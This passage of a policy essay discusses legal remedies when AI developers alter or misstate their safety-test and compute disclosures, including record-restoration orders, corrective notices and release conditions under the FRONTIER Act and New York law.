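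Companies have less protection for false statements about their own business. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that Nike's public statements about conditions at its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, which the state may punish if it is misleading. A company's statements about its safety tests look similar, especially if the company uses those statements to attract customers.

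### Restoring the record

A fine punishes the company but leaves the altered text online. A judge can correct the public record by ordering the company to restore the old version, show the date of each change and keep both versions available. The FRONTIER Act would let attorneys general ask for such an order. California's attorney general could seek one under the state's Unfair Competition Law. New York's Act mentions only financial penalties, but it preserves remedies under other laws, and the state's attorney general can already ask a court to stop repeated fraud or illegality.

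The order is useful only if somebody, ideally an independent archive, still has the old text.

Restoring the true version doesn't inform people who already relied on the false one, so a court may also order a corrective notice. In 1977 an appeals court upheld an order requiring the maker of Listerine mouthwash to state in its advertising that the product wouldn't prevent colds or sore throats. Such notices can take a long time to appear if the company fights over the wording. In 2006 a judge ordered American tobacco companies to publish corrections, but the newspaper and television notices didn't begin until November 2017.

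A register law could avoid much of that argument by fixing the wording in advance: "Example Labs changed this figure from 8 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 on 3 May and announced the change on 9 August." The registrar could publish that sentence itself, without forcing the company to say anything.

The strongest incentive may be to make a release conditional on a current filing, since drug companies reported their trials reliably when they needed approval to sell a product. New York's Act and the FRONTIER Act both do this, but only for a disclosure statement that leaves out compute.

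The FRONTIER Act would fine a large developer $10,000 a day for operating a model without that statement. That is about $3.65 million a year, which the imaginary $50 billion company would earn in less than 40 minutes. The injunction would be the greater threat, but a judge may hesitate to punish a late form by shutting down a service that hospitals and businesses use.

Blocking the next release would be more practical than shutting down existing services. Before launching a model, the company would need a receipt from the registrar for its compute and decision entries, and would have to make any overdue corrections. A missing receipt is easy to prove, so the attorney general could seek an order within days, before customers come to depend on the model. Models that the company keeps for its own researchers have no launch to block, so the law would need daily fines and an auditor who can inspect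 the company's job logs.
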